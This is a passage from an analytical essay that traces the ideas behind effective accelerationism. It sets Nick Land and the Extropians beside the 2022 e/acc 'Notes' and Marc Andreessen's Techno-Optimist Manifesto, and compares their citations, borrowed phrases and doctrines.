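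Taylor also argues that values depend on how an agent pictures the world. A rabbit, for example, has no opinion about how to arrange computers around a distant star. Some human values apply only to the world as people now understand it, and people will have to think further before those values can guide a superintelligence. Taylor knows of no satisfactory way to carry old values over into a new picture of the world, though some seem to carry over easily, as when people learned that water is made of hydrogen and oxygen and still wanted to drink it.

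Her most technical argument is that nobody can tell from an agent's behaviour where its beliefs end and its values begin. Suppose a homeowner will pay up to £2,000 to insure against a flood. The homeowner may put the chance of a flood at 1 per cent and value the damage at £200,000, or put the chance at 2 per cent and value the damage at £100,000. Either way, the expected loss is £2,000 and the choice is the same. In general, one can double the probability that an agent gives to a situation, halve the weight it puts on what happens there, and leave all its decisions unchanged. Everyone agrees that thinking changes beliefs. If the line between beliefs and values is partly a matter of convention, it is hard to be sure that thinking leaves values unchanged.

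These arguments count against Yudkowsky's stronger claim, that any goal fits any level of intelligence equally well, but they barely weaken the basic thesis. Taylor herself sees no good reason to doubt that something very close to a perfect paperclip maximiser could exist, although she is less sure that anyone could build one or that one is likely to appear.

She guesses that the truth lies about three degrees from Land's diagonal, though she admits it is unclear what the number measures. In practice she sides with neither camp. She thinks it is probably impossible to give a superintelligence the values that people have now, and she doesn't support a worldwide halt to AI to give researchers time to try. She advises steering with the current instead. She suspects that humanity's lasting influence may be like that of the QWERTY keyboard, an early accident that later technology never removed.

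Another LessWrong user objected that if superintelligences can end up with different values, it still matters which values they get. Taylor answered that people have less influence over this than the objection suggests. The objection still seems right to me about what is at stake, whatever the odds of success. A small early change could lead to a very different future, and people would care very much whether that future had any people in it.

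### What the Extropians assumed

In his writings of the 1990s, More did not treat a machine's goals as a separate problem. He expected people to merge with their machines or to keep them as tools, and in either case people would supply the goals. Even his reply to Vinge dealt only with how fast a superintelligence could change the world.

Moravec was less consistent. In his interview he described loving robots, which are hard to reconcile with the competing machines in "Pigs in Cyberspace". Those machines are much closer to Land's view. Yudkowsky has since written that in his early years he expected a sufficiently intelligent machine to work out what was right and do it. He gave up that belief and founded a research programme on the opposite assumption. Land never believed the machine would be good, but he kept the idea that intelligence would choose its own goal.

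The two traditions also came to share the word "extropy". Land used it as the title of a Xenosystems post, and jessicata traces that title to More's institute. Land used the term for a local reduction in disorder and defined it as "what it is for something to work". More had insisted that extropy was only a metaphor, but Land made it part of his account of what intelligence does. By the time e/acc appeared, a reader could have learned the Extropians' term from Land.

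## Whom do the founding e/acc texts of 2022 cite?

In July 2022, Beff Jezos and Bayeslord published on Substack the fullest account of e/acc's ideas from its first months. Most of the people they credit are scientists. Land is the only member of either 1990s group they name, and he appears only in a footnote. They do not use the word "extropy".

### Texts written in a hurry

Swarthy's post, "Effective Accelerationism", went up around 31 May 2022, the month of Jezos's first tweet about the movement. On 10 July, Jezos and Bayeslord (2022) published *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which gave what they called a physics-first view of the same ideas. It appeared in *Beff's Newsletter*, which Reletter lists as having only two issues and whose author describes himself as a "cosmic post-humanist". The piece is a list of short points summing up the group's conversations, and Jezos and Bayeslord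 admit that they put it together quickly. They refer readers to Bayeslord's recent posts and to Swarthy's post, which they call the original.

The group did not want to write at length, so its texts contain few references. diyhpl.us' transcript *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023) records a March 2023 discussion of the movement's beginnings between Jezos, Bayeslord and Marc Andreessen on Twitter Spaces, the site's live audio service. Bayeslord recalled that they were busy and did not want to write 50,000-word rebuttals for LessWrong. They put their principles online and assumed that "people who know will know". He thought the vagueness had helped e/acc spread because it gave critics less to attack.

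Jezos also said in that conversation that he thought a user called Zesty had come up with the name. So someone other than the two men who later explained it may have attached "/acc" to the movement, and that person may have known either more or less about earlier accelerationism than they did.

Michelle Santiago Cortés, in *E/acc rising*, quotes an e/acc manifesto that appears to be Swarthy's. Its writer says that the engine of technocapitalism "cannot be stopped", and that e/acc should maximise "the probability of the technocapital singularity" so that new kinds of consciousness can flourish. The writer also appeals to the second law of thermodynamics, by which disorder in an isolated system never decreases, and describes the universe as "an optimization process creating life which constantly expands". If this is the May post, e/acc was already using thermodynamics and Land's phrase "technocapital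 singularity" some six weeks before the July piece, and Jezos and Bayeslord could have taken the phrase from Swarthy.

### From heat to capitalism

*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* starts with the origin of life. Jezos and Bayeslord refer to Jeremy England, a physicist who worked at MIT. England proposed a process he called dissipative adaptation, in which matter driven by an outside source of energy tends to settle into arrangements that are good at absorbing that energy and giving it off as heat. Living things are very good at both, so on his view physics might make the appearance of life less surprising.

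The mathematics behind the idea compares a process with the same process run backwards. In 1999, Gavin Crooks showed that for a small system in a bath at a steady temperature, the forward path is more likely than its reverse by a factor of e^(Q/kT), where Q is the heat released into the bath, T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. If the heat released is ten times kT, the forward path is about 22,000 times as likely. Steps that release a lot of heat are therefore very unlikely to be reversed, and a system that keeps taking them can get stuck in the arrangements they lead to.

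Jezos and Bayeslord seem to have had that exponential factor in mind when they wrote that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy available to do work) and turns it into entropy. Getting from Crooks's comparison to a ranking of whole futures requires further assumptions, which they do not state. They describe evolution as one case of the principle, because copies of an organism use up energy faster than a single organism does. They see intelligence as a faster version of the same adaptation, since it finds patterns that lead to more resources. In their account, people form larger units such as companies and states, which compete, and capitalism moves resources towards the ones that are useful to civilisation and is "hence a form of intelligence".

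Jezos and Bayeslord cite Ronald Fisher, the British statistician and geneticist, to argue against regulation. According to Fisher's theorem, natural selection raises the average fitness of a population at a rate that depends on how much fitness varies within it. Suppose half the firms in an industry grow by 20 per cent a year and the other half, which start at the same size, do not grow. Average growth is 10 per cent in the first year, but the faster firms then make up more of the industry, so the average rises to about 10.9 per cent in the second. If instead half the firms grow by 30 per cent and half shrink by 10 per cent, the average rises from 10 per cent to about 13.6 per cent. Doubling the gap between growth rates makes the improvement four times as large. Jezos and Bayeslord conclude that officials who reduce variety, for example by holding every company to the same rules, also slow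 adaptation.

They conclude that people should let the system adapt by itself and help intelligence move to non-biological bodies so that it can spread to the stars. They say the process tends towards a limit, which they call the technocapital singularity.

### Who is named

The table lists the people, movements and organisations named in the *Notes*, leaving out Jezos's mention of himself.

| Name | Mentions | Where | Purpose |
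|---|---|---|---|
| Jeremy England | 1 | Main text | Life as a way of using up energy |
| Christopher Jarzynski and Gavin Crooks | 1 each | Main text | The theorem behind England's idea |
| Ronald Fisher | 1 | Main text | The value of variety |
| Balaji Srinivasan | 1 | Footnote | Competing "network states" |
| Nick Land | 1 | Footnote | Capitalism as intelligence |
| Swarthy and Bayeslord | 1 each | End of main text | Further reading |
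| Transhumanism | 2 | Main text | A view that is too attached to human beings |
| Post-humanism | 1 | Main text | The view that some of e/acc's supporters hold |
| Effective altruism | 2 | Main text and footnote | An opponent |
| Chinese Communist Party | 1 | Main text | An example of total surveillance |
| Extropy, the Extropians, Max More | 0 | | |
| Hayek, Moravec, Vinge | 0 | | |

The main text credits only four people from outside the movement, all of them scientists. The footnotes cite two more, Land and Srinivasan, whose ideas are political or philosophical.

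The scientific references are imprecise. Jezos and Bayeslord credit a single "Jarzynski-Crooks fluctuation dissipation theorem", but Jarzynski's equality and Crooks's theorem are separate, closely related results. Physicists use "fluctuation-dissipation theorem" for an older result. Jezos was a trained physicist, so haste is a more likely explanation than ignorance. If he wrote this casually about his own subject, little can be inferred from the exact wording of his footnote about a philosopher.

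### The footnote

The footnote, attached to the sentence that calls capitalism a form of intelligence, says that this view "was also something that Nick Land would emphasize" in his "original founding text for accelerationism". This is good evidence that at least one of the writers knew Land's argument well enough to attribute the right claim to him.

The footnote is weaker evidence that the claim came from Land. The word "also" presents him as someone who had the same idea. The argument doesn't depend on the footnote, but it would lose its first step without England. Still, people often reach a conclusion before they find the argument they like best for it. Jezos or Bayeslord could have found the idea of intelligent capital in Land and then worked out a way to reach it from physics, and the finished text would look the same.

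Giulio Prisco, an Italian futurist who joined the Extropians in the 1990s, helps to identify the Land essay they meant. In *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (Turing Church, 2023), he mentions the footnote and says Land's text is also in *Fanged Noumena*. That book collects Land's writing from 1987 to 2007, which rules out "The Dark Enlightenment", "Teleoplexy" and the most obvious guess, "A Quick and Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism", which Obsolete Capitalism carried in May 2017.

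Two essays in the book fit the footnote well. "Machinic Desire" calls markets the "immanent intelligence" of the economy, which is close to the sentence that the footnote supports, and "Meltdown" opens with the technocapital singularity. "Meltdown" is the better guess because it is much more famous, and so more likely to be seen as a founding text. Either way, Jezos and Bayeslord were pointing their readers to Land's work from the 1990s, not his neoreactionary writing of 2012.

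It is historically doubtful to call the essay a founding text, since it became part of an accelerationist tradition only after Noys had supplied the word. Jezos and Bayeslord adopted this later grouping, so their footnote is partly a claim that e/acc descends from that tradition.

Prisco describes an e/acc newsletter that collects the movement's foundational writings, including the *Notes*, and then says that the reference to Land is in a note to the "original version". This suggests that the reprint left the note out, though Prisco does not say so directly. The original has three footnotes. If the reprint also dropped the other two, on Srinivasan and effective altruism, somebody probably copied the list without bothering with the notes, rather than deliberately breaking with Land. Whatever the reason for the omission, readers of the reprint would find Land's phrase in the text without attribution.

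### A phrase without its owner

Jezos and Bayeslord write that people often call the limit of the adaptation process the "technocapital singularity", without saying who does. The phrase is so odd that it must come from Land, directly or indirectly, but "often" suggests that the two knew it as a common expression, which they could have picked up on Twitter.

Jezos and Bayeslord's footnote on Srinivasan uses the slogan "code is law", which is associated with the American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig. In 1999 Lessig pointed out that software controls what people can do online much as laws do, and warned that those who write it have a kind of power that the public should watch. Cryptocurrency enthusiasts later turned his observation into an ideal, in which programs enforce agreements and nobody can interfere. Jezos and Bayeslord use the slogan in this later sense, so its appearance in their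 footnote doesn't suggest that they are followers of Lessig.

Jezos and Bayeslord may similarly have kept Land's phrase but replaced most of its meaning. Land attached it to a timetable that ends at a particular moment. Jezos and Bayeslord give no dates, and by an "asymptotic limit" they mean something that a process keeps approaching. They use the phrase for the goal of a growing civilisation that captures more and more energy.

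Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, may be the source of another unacknowledged phrase. Jezos and Bayeslord want to carry "the light of consciousness/intelligence" to the stars, and Truthdig's *'Effective Accelerationism' and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* quotes Musk on the need to "maintain the light of consciousness". Jezos praised Musk repeatedly in the Spaces conversation, so he plausibly took the words from him. Jezos would have come across a phrase in common use among technologists in 2022 far more easily than one from an Extropian magazine that had stopped printing in the 1990s.

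### Transhumanism as a view to outgrow

Jezos and Bayeslord mention transhumanism twice, both times critically. They first suggest that transhumanists are attached to biological bodies, whereas e/acc has "no particular allegiance" to them. This is wrong about the Extropians. More's 1996 Principles included uploading among the possible ways to defeat death, and *Extropy* ran articles on how much computer memory uploading would need. Truthdig makes the same objection about transhumanists in general, saying that most would be content with bodies of metal and plastic. Jezos and Bayeslord probably didn't have the Extropian literature fresh in mind when they drew this contrast.

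The other mention comes closer to a real difference. Jezos and Bayeslord object to "focusing strictly on transhumanism as the only moral path forward" because that keeps the human form as the starting point. They predict that people will come to see this view as they now see the belief that the sun goes round the earth. Max More is open to this objection even though he would have given up his biological body, because he started from existing people and wanted them to become posthuman.

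But one can deny that transhumanism is the only path and still support it. Jezos told Andreessen in 2023 that he had come to e/acc with a "cosmic posthumanist/transhumanist bent", combining two terms that he and Bayeslord had distinguished the year before. Truthdig also quotes him as keen to fund ways of augmenting people with machines, which he called the "transhumanist path forward". The criticism in the *Notes* shows that the two men knew transhumanism as a position and wanted to go further, but it does not show which transhumanists they had read, if any.

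### Bataille, by way of Reddit

Georges Bataille is a supposed source, but the text does not mention him. He appears in a summary of the argument posted by a LessWrong user who wanted to know whether e/acc's physics made sense, and many readers must have met the movement there. According to the summary, life tries to capture free energy, and this may be what Bataille called the accursed share.

A real reference to Bataille would be important evidence that e/acc descends from Land, because Land wrote his only academic book about Bataille and the Extropians had no interest in him. Neon Vagabond explains that Land drew from Bataille's theory of surplus energy the idea that capital and technology arise to absorb the surplus and turn it into entropy faster. That sounds much like Jezos and Bayeslord's claim that life spreads because more living things turn free energy into entropy more quickly.

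The comparison came from a thread on a Reddit forum for philosophy questions, not from e/acc's founders. *What's the deal with effective accelerationism (e/acc)*, a LessWrong post, cites the thread in its footnotes as the source of the summary. The Reddit user was trying to explain e/acc to philosophers, and qualified the mention of Bataille with "perhaps". The post also opens with a definition of e/acc as an ideology that draws on Land, which it took from Know Your Meme, an encyclopedia of internet memes, rather than from the founders.

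The comparison is also loose. Bataille's accursed share is the surplus that must be wasted on festivals, monuments or wars. In physics, free energy is energy that can still do work, and Jezos and Bayeslord want civilisation to use as much of it as possible to grow. They credit their version to Jeremy England, and there is no reason to doubt them.

### What the silence can show

The *Notes* never name Nick Bostrom's 2019 paper "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", but Bayeslord told Andreessen, when describing how e/acc began, that it had alarmed him. Bostrom considered whether a future invention might make it easy for a few people to destroy civilisation, and asked what could prevent this. Bayeslord, who admitted that he was paraphrasing heavily, understood his answer as a world government with predictive policing and surveillance of everybody. The pandemic made this seem more realistic to him,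 and so did the growing political influence of Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire who was then effective altruism's most prominent donor.

The only traces of Bostrom's paper in the July text are a general attack on top-down control and a passing reference to a Chinese-style panopticon, a system in which the authorities can watch everyone. Yet Bayeslord says the paper was one of the reasons for starting the movement. Bostrom had also taken part in Extropian discussions in the 1990s, so a thinker with roots in that circle did influence e/acc, by giving its founders something to oppose. Counting names would miss this influence.

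Hayek's influence is less certain. Jezos and Bayeslord argue that rulers cannot steer an economy because the information they receive is incomplete and gets worse as it travels up a hierarchy. Max More made much the same argument in 1991, drawing on Hayek. Jezos and Bayeslord use the control-engineering term "partial observability" where an economist would talk about dispersed knowledge. They might have learned the argument from Hayek, an Extropian or a libertarian on Twitter, or worked it out from engineering, and nothing in the text favours one of these explanations over the others.

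The lack of any mention of Extropy is only weak evidence against an Extropian influence. How much it should count depends on how often the writers name their sources. Suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that the Extropians influenced the text. If the writers would name such an influence 80 per cent of the time, finding no mention should lower that estimate to about 17 per cent. If they would name it only 20 per cent of the time, the estimate should fall only to about 44 per cent. The lower rate is more realistic, because Bostrom is missing, two borrowed phrases are uncredited and Bayeslord openly relies on readers who already knew.

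The same habits could hide a larger debt to Land. Bayeslord said that the word "accelerationism" was already somewhat controversial on the left. Writers who hoped to attract engineers of every political opinion therefore had a motive to lead with thermodynamics and mention a neoreactionary philosopher only in the notes, though nobody in the group has said they did this. They could also have had the opposite motive, since citing a difficult philosopher can make a list of slogans look deeper than it is. The technology critic Molly White argues in Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* that e/acc puts only "a thin philosophical veneer" on what the industry wanted anyway. If she is right, even a long list of citations would be weak evidence of where e/acc's convictions came from.

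A cited writer can also pass on ideas from people who are not cited. Srinivasan, an entrepreneur and former partner at Andreessen's venture capital firm, had published his book *The Network State* on 4 July, six days before the *Notes* appeared. A network state begins as an online community, buys land in various places and eventually seeks recognition from other governments. Jezos and Bayeslord liked the idea of many such states competing for members and money until the best forms of government emerged. Tom Bell had wanted courts to compete for customers in 1991, and Yarvin had later imagined a patchwork of small states run like companies, which Land took up. The July footnote credits only *The Network State*, but any ideas Srinivasan had absorbed from either tradition would have reached his readers through the book, whether or not they knew the source.

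Verdon's mention of cosmism elsewhere is more suggestive of the Extropian side. Truthdig quotes him saying that e/acc "adds pinches of cosmism to the basic accelerationist framework". Cosmism began with nineteenth-century Russian thinkers who hoped to conquer death and settle space. Ben Goertzel, the chronicler of the Extropians, revived the name for *A Cosmist Manifesto* in 2010, and Prisco calls himself both a cosmist and an Extropian. Verdon could have come across the idea through Goertzel and Prisco or through the Russians, and his remark doesn't show which.

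## Whom does the Techno-Optimist Manifesto of 2023 claim as its forebears?

Marc Andreessen's manifesto, published fifteen months after the *Notes*, lists 56 forebears, including Nick Land but not Max More. Jezos and Bayeslord had supplied no comparable list. Andreessen also borrowed a term from Land for a central part of his argument, but he used it to argue that technology and markets serve people, which the Extropians believed and Land denies.

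Andreessen co-wrote Mosaic, the first widely used web browser, then co-founded Netscape and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which published the manifesto on its website on 16 October 2023. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) consists mostly of short declarations that begin "We believe". According to Wikipedia's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the essay has about 5,200 words in 15 parts and is considered a manifesto for e/acc.

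Andreessen never uses the name "effective accelerationism" in the manifesto, but he says he believes in "accelerationism" and lists both Jezos and Bayeslord. He had discussed the movement with them on Twitter in March 2023. He also calls the market economy "a form of intelligence", the words they had used for capitalism in 2022, and his belief in "embracing variance" recalls their argument from Fisher. Neither phrase is distinctive enough to prove much alone, but together with the conversation and the list, they make it hard to doubt that e/acc influenced him.

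### Fifty-six patron saints

Andreessen calls the people on his list the "Patron Saints of Techno-Optimism" and offers their work in place of endnotes. The list is alphabetical by first name, with three Twitter accounts at the top, so the order doesn't reflect importance. The table groups the names by what each person is best known for. Some placements are debatable, since people like George Gilder have written about both economics and computing.

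| Group | Number | Names |
|---|---|---|
| Free-market economists | 11 | Adam Smith, David Ricardo, Frederic Bastiat, Ludwig von Mises, Friedrich Hayek, Israel Kirzner, Milton Friedman, David Friedman, Thomas Sowell, Julian Simon, Deirdre McCloskey |
| Other economists | 9 | Joseph Schumpeter, Vilfredo Pareto, Paul Romer, William Nordhaus, Joel Mokyr, Paul Collier, Brad DeLong, Dambisa Moyo, William Lewis |
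| Libertarian and pro-market writers | 8 | Isabel Paterson, Rose Wilder Lane, Virginia Postrel, Johan Norberg, Marian Tupy, Matt Ridley, George Gilder, and John Galt, who is fictional |
| Scientists, technologists and writers on innovation | 15 | Ray Kurzweil, Doug Engelbart, Ada Lovelace, John von Neumann, Richard Feynman, David Deutsch, Stephen Wolfram, Buckminster Fuller, Stewart Brand, Kevin Kelly, Louis Rossetto, Clayton Christensen, Calestous Juma, Elting Morison, @PessimistsArc |
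| Philosophers, historians, artists and political writers | 10 | Friedrich Nietzsche, Bertrand Russell, Neven Sesardic, James Carse, James Burnham, Martin Gurri, Paul Johnson, Frederick Jackson Turner, Andy Warhol, Filippo Tommaso Marinetti |
| E/acc accounts | 2 | @BasedBeffJezos, @bayeslord |
| Nick Land | 1 | |

Half the names belong to economists or pro-market writers. Land is the only member of either 1990s group.

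Two of the technologists had taken part in Extropian events. Extropy Institute's *Conferences & Summits* lists Kevin Kelly, an editor and writer on technology, as speaking on "neo-biological civilization" at the 1997 conference. It lists the inventor Ray Kurzweil as keynote speaker in 2001, with a talk called "The Singularity Is Near", and again at an online summit in 2004. More (2001), in *Extro-5 conference*, told the mailing list that Kurzweil would appear by video for two and a half hours, sponsored by his own company. He also announced David Friedman, an economist who thinks markets could replace the state altogether, but the institute's programme for the event does not include him.

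Books provide three more ties to the Extropians. In 1996, More told Extropians to read ten works first, including Friedman's *The Machinery of Freedom*, Julian Simon's *The Ultimate Resource* and Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged*, whose hero is John Galt. These choices show what the Extropians admired, but not that Simon or Rand had anything to do with the group.

Andreessen's list includes none of the leading Extropians, such as More, Tom Bell, Natasha Vita-More, Robin Hanson, Hal Finney and Nick Szabo. It also omits Moravec and Vinge, whom he could have discovered through either of the 1990s groups. These omissions are evidence against a conscious debt to the Extropians, since he had room for 56 names and included some obscure ones. They don't rule out a debt, because people leave important names off such lists. More's own 1996 reading list, for example, omits Hayek, although the fifth of More's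 principles was Hayek's "Spontaneous Order".

### A machine that "works for us"

Andreessen opens the manifesto's section "The Techno-Capital Machine" by writing that technology and markets together make "what Nick Land has termed the techno-capital machine", an engine of endless growth and abundance. In "Meltdown", Land had written of a technocapital singularity, at which the process escapes human control. Andreessen's phrase replaces "singularity" with "machine", a word that ordinarily means something people build and use.

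He then explains how the machine works. Trade lets people specialise, which makes goods cheaper and leaves buyers with money to spare. Because human wants never end, buyers spend that money on something else, and entrepreneurs hire people and build machines to supply it. Better ideas also replace worse ones. He says this spiral had been running for hundreds of years and by 2019 had produced more jobs, at higher wages, than the world had ever had.

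Land had described a similar circuit in "Circuitries", but he and Andreessen disagree about what keeps it going. Andreessen thinks it needs customers, whose endless wants keep it from stopping, while Land treats customers as a stage that capital passes through. Andreessen concludes that the machine "is not anti-human" and may be the most pro-human thing there is. He later adds that people will always be "the masters of technology, not mastered by technology", which directly contradicts Land's reversal of means and ends.

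Andreessen cites the historical record of rising wages and falling prices. That record is impressive, but it doesn't refute Land, who never claimed that capitalism had made people poorer. Capitalism would benefit people while it depended on them as workers and buyers, but Land's forecast is about what happens once machines can operate without them.

For that period Andreessen relies on Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage, which he says guarantees high employment at any level of technology. Suppose a machine can write 100 reports or cook 20 meals in an hour, while a person can write one report or cook one meal. The machine gives up five reports for each meal it cooks, but the person gives up only one, so both sides gain if the person cooks and the machine writes, even though the machine is better at both tasks. But if anyone can rent another machine for $10 an hour, cooking a meal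 by machine costs 50 cents (leaving out the ingredients), and the person can't charge much more than that for an hour's work. Comparative advantage therefore doesn't ensure that people earn enough to live on. They could still live well if they owned the machines or if diners insisted on human cooks, but Ricardo's principle doesn't guarantee either condition.

Andreessen gets closest to Land when he calls for putting intelligence and energy into "a positive feedback loop" and driving both "to infinity". Plant and Land celebrated this kind of runaway process in the 1990s. He also grants that machines take some decisions away from people. But his feedback loop is meant to make everything people want abundant, and he thinks the freedom abundance brings more than makes up for the lost decisions.

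Andreessen's definition of accelerationism owes more to Kurzweil than to Land. Kurzweil's Law of Accelerating Returns holds that each technological advance speeds up the next. Andreessen defines accelerationism as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development" to make sure the law comes true. It is strange for a law to need deliberate effort, and Land doesn't think anybody propels the process. Sobchak quotes him in *In conversation with Nick Land, the 'father of accelerationism'* (*The Spectator*, October 2025) as saying, "You can't command the process, but you can move with it."

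### The manifesto beside the Extropian Principles

Of the five Extropian Principles of 1996, Dynamic Optimism and Spontaneous Order are the closest to Andreessen's views. Max More described optimism as a reason to act, contrasted it with blind faith, and told Extropians to stop dwelling on their mistakes "in a victimizing, punishing manner". Andreessen calls "victim mentality" a curse, rejects resentment, and quotes the physicist David Deutsch as saying that we have a duty to be optimistic because the future is open.

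On markets, More wrote that prices carry more information than any person or organisation could gather, and he rejected control by "self-proclaimed experts". Andreessen says that prices encode information, that central planners know nothing, and that credentialed experts are playing God. But he is friendlier to government than More was. He sees no conflict between profits and a welfare system that protects vulnerable people, and he wants America and its allied democracies to be militarily strong. More had expected society to evolve away from democracy towards a network of independent agents.

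Boundless Expansion, More's demand for limitless growth, only partly matches the manifesto. More and Andreessen both expect humanity to settle space, and both think markets and invention can overcome resource shortages. More also wanted an unlimited lifespan, which Andreessen doesn't ask for, and expected to see this future himself. Andreessen hopes AI will prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire, but he puts most of his hope in having more people, perhaps 50 billion on Earth and later many more on other planets. He asks what world "we" are building for our children and their children.

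Andreessen and More differ more sharply on Self-Transformation. Andreessen's section "Becoming Technological Supermen" is about technical education, practical skills and working in teams, not brain implants. He says machines will augment human intelligence, but the goal is "becoming fully human", whereas More wanted to "surpass the confines of our humanity". Andreessen also adopts what the economist Thomas Sowell calls the Constrained Vision, which means taking people as they are, flaws included. A transhumanist can share his distrust of planners, but not the idea that we should work around human nature rather than improve it.

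The Extropians were more cautious than Andreessen on the remaining principle, Intelligent Technology. Max More wanted to surge ahead, but he favoured "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies". The institute's 2001 conference included Yudkowsky on a panel about making superintelligence friendly. Andreessen counts "existential risk" among the slogans of a campaign to demoralise society, and says that preventing a life-saving AI from existing is "a form of murder".

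The Extropians and Andreessen also both listed their opponents. The Extropy Institute's introduction to its 1997 conference named religious fundamentalists, opponents of biotechnology, extreme environmentalists, Luddites, and postmodernists "with their attack on science and reason". In 2004 the institute held a summit to challenge the precautionary principle, which Andreessen calls deeply immoral. His other enemies include communism, bureaucracy and the idea of limits to growth. He says he believes in Enlightenment values, as the Extropians did. Many Extropians would have classed Land, who built his philosophy on Deleuze and Guattari, as a postmodernist.

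### Borrowed words and borrowed values

Andreessen could use Land's term "techno-capital" without sharing Land's opinion of what it describes, much as cryptocurrency enthusiasts had done with Lessig's "code is law". The term refers to technology and markets working together. Someone who agrees that they form a single loop can welcome it because they expect it to make humans rich or because they expect it to eliminate them.

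Andreessen also borrows selectively from Marinetti, another of his saints. His manifesto paraphrases Marinetti's 1909 Italian Futurist manifesto, which it calls "a manifesto of a different time and place", and replaces "poetry" with "technology". Postrel, who is also on the list of saints, considered objecting to Marinetti's inclusion because he had called for war for its own sake and for the destruction of museums. Andreessen wants neither. He adopted Marinetti's combative language without his programme, so naming Land as a saint doesn't commit him to Land's programme either.

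Andreessen could have written "market economy" instead of "techno-capital machine" and never mentioned Land without losing any of his arguments in that section. Without Ricardo, Hayek and Simon, he would lose his reasons for expecting full employment, distrusting planners and welcoming a much larger population. Besides the term, Land may have given him the habit of treating technology and capital as one thing. But Andreessen didn't need Land for that, because Paul Romer, another of the manifesto's "patron saints", won a Nobel Prize for work on how markets produce the ideas that drive growth.

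The podcast *Acid Horizon* discussed the manifesto in an episode subtitled "Nick Land for Tech Bros". The guest, Xenogothic, wrote in *Effective Accelerationism* (2023) that e/acc rebranded "neoliberalist market optimism" and dropped the revolutionary feeling of earlier accelerationism. The subtitle describes the manifesto's vocabulary well, as Xenogothic's remark does its values.

If the values didn't come from Land, they might have come from the Extropians. Noahpinion's *Thoughts on techno-optimism* praised the manifesto's "extropian enthusiasm", although the adjective describes its mood and not its sources. A simpler explanation is that Andreessen and More read the same books. Andreessen credits the argument about dispersed knowledge to Hayek and the phrase "the ultimate resource" to Simon. He also credits David Friedman with the point that people do things for others only out of love,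 for money or under force, which Friedman makes in *The Machinery of Freedom*, one of the ten books More recommended. Virginia Postrel is another possible source of the same ideas. Stanford University's *Virginia Postrel* (2007) explains that her philosophy of "dynamism" favours spontaneous order over control from above. Her philosophy doesn't require anybody to become posthuman.

Andreessen's own account of his ideas supports this. In *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism*, Pethokoukis asked him about a critic who had dismissed the manifesto as a hodgepodge of bad libertarian economics. Andreessen accepted only the word "hodgepodge". He said that the Democrats of Bill Clinton and Al Gore would have been fine with much of it in the 1990s, and he explained his views through Adam Smith, Bastiat and Sowell. He also said of technology, "We are in charge of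 the tool."

The manifesto would show a specifically Extropian debt only if it contained something that Hayek and Simon did not offer, such as cryonics, uploading, indefinite life or the word "extropy". It contains none of these. Kurzweil is the most likely link between the Extropians and the manifesto, because he spoke to the Extropians and Andreessen builds on his law. But Kurzweil published the law in a 1999 book, two years before his first keynote for the institute, and Andreessen left out the part of his thought that Extropians liked best. *Live from Extro 5* (Reason, 2001) quotes Kurzweil predicting that by 2040 the biological part of a person's thinking "won't be very important", and the manifesto contains nothing similar.

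### "Favorite philosopher"

Andreessen has praised Land more warmly elsewhere than in the manifesto. He has called Land his "favorite philosopher", according to Kritik Bakis' *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (2026), a repost of a *New Yorker* article from early that year. The article doesn't include when he said this or which of Land's ideas he had in mind, so the remark is good evidence of admiration but doesn't show how closely he had read Land when he wrote the manifesto.

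Two partners at Andreessen's firm and a colleague also discussed Land in October 2025, in a segment called "Who Is Nick Land?" on one of the firm's podcasts (*Monitoring the Situation #3*, Dell, Boyle and colleagues, 2025). Andreessen did not take part. In August 2025, the firm had posted his conversation with the podcaster James Ellis, *AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen* (Andreessen and Ellis, 2025). The episode's description traces e/acc to thermodynamics, as Jezos and Bayeslord had, and doesn't mention Land.

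Despite the admiration, Andreessen's and Land's conclusions remain as far apart as before. In January 2026 the firm reissued a 2023 conversation in which Andreessen defended the manifesto. The *New Yorker* article describes a party for Land in San Francisco, where the musician Grimes asked him whether machines could be made to serve human ends or whether AI would eat the universe. Land answered that human desire is only a vessel for the feedback between commerce and technology. He predicted that AI would persuade her that "technology eating the universe is more beautiful".

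## Do e/acc's doctrines match Land's or the Extropians'?

Andreessen used Land's term to express the opposite hope, so e/acc's vocabulary is a poor guide to its beliefs, and it is better to compare claims. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Jezos and Bayeslord say that intelligence need not stay biological, that e/acc follows the "will of the universe", that markets work better than central control, that conscious minds will outcompete unconscious ones, and that consciousness should spread to the stars. Verdon explained much of this doctrine in a long conversation on the Lex Fridman Podcast in December 2023 (*Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*), soon after *Forbes* had identified him as Jezos.

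### Leaving biology behind

Land would agree that intelligence need not stay biological. Max More would agree only conditionally, because he was willing to give up his body only if he himself survived.

Jezos and Bayeslord argue that humans would never have existed if every earlier species had been scared of "evolutionary forks from itself". In software, a fork is a copy that develops separately while the original carries on, but in evolution the original species often dies out, as *Homo erectus* did. A *Homo erectus* who cared about the future might have welcomed descendants who kept some of its ways and feared an unrelated rival. Jezos and Bayeslord don't distinguish between heirs and rivals, and neither does Land, but the difference is crucial for More.

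Their comparison with the old belief that the sun goes round the earth resembles one by Lê, whom Mind Matters (2026) quotes asking why people still believe that reality revolves around them "as their centre of gravity". Verdon repeated the comparison when talking to Fridman, but drew a conclusion that Land would not. He said that people had survived learning that the earth was not the centre, and had gone on to build satellites that warn them of solar flares. He expected that giving up human intelligence as the standard would be good for people too.

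Verdon could have reached this view without Land. In *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations*, Thomas traces "up-wing" politics, the hope of overcoming all natural limits, to early transhumanism. He thinks cybernetics then helped its supporters put "Life itself" at the centre instead of the human being. Verdon told Fridman that e/acc was neither left-wing nor right-wing but "more like up versus down".

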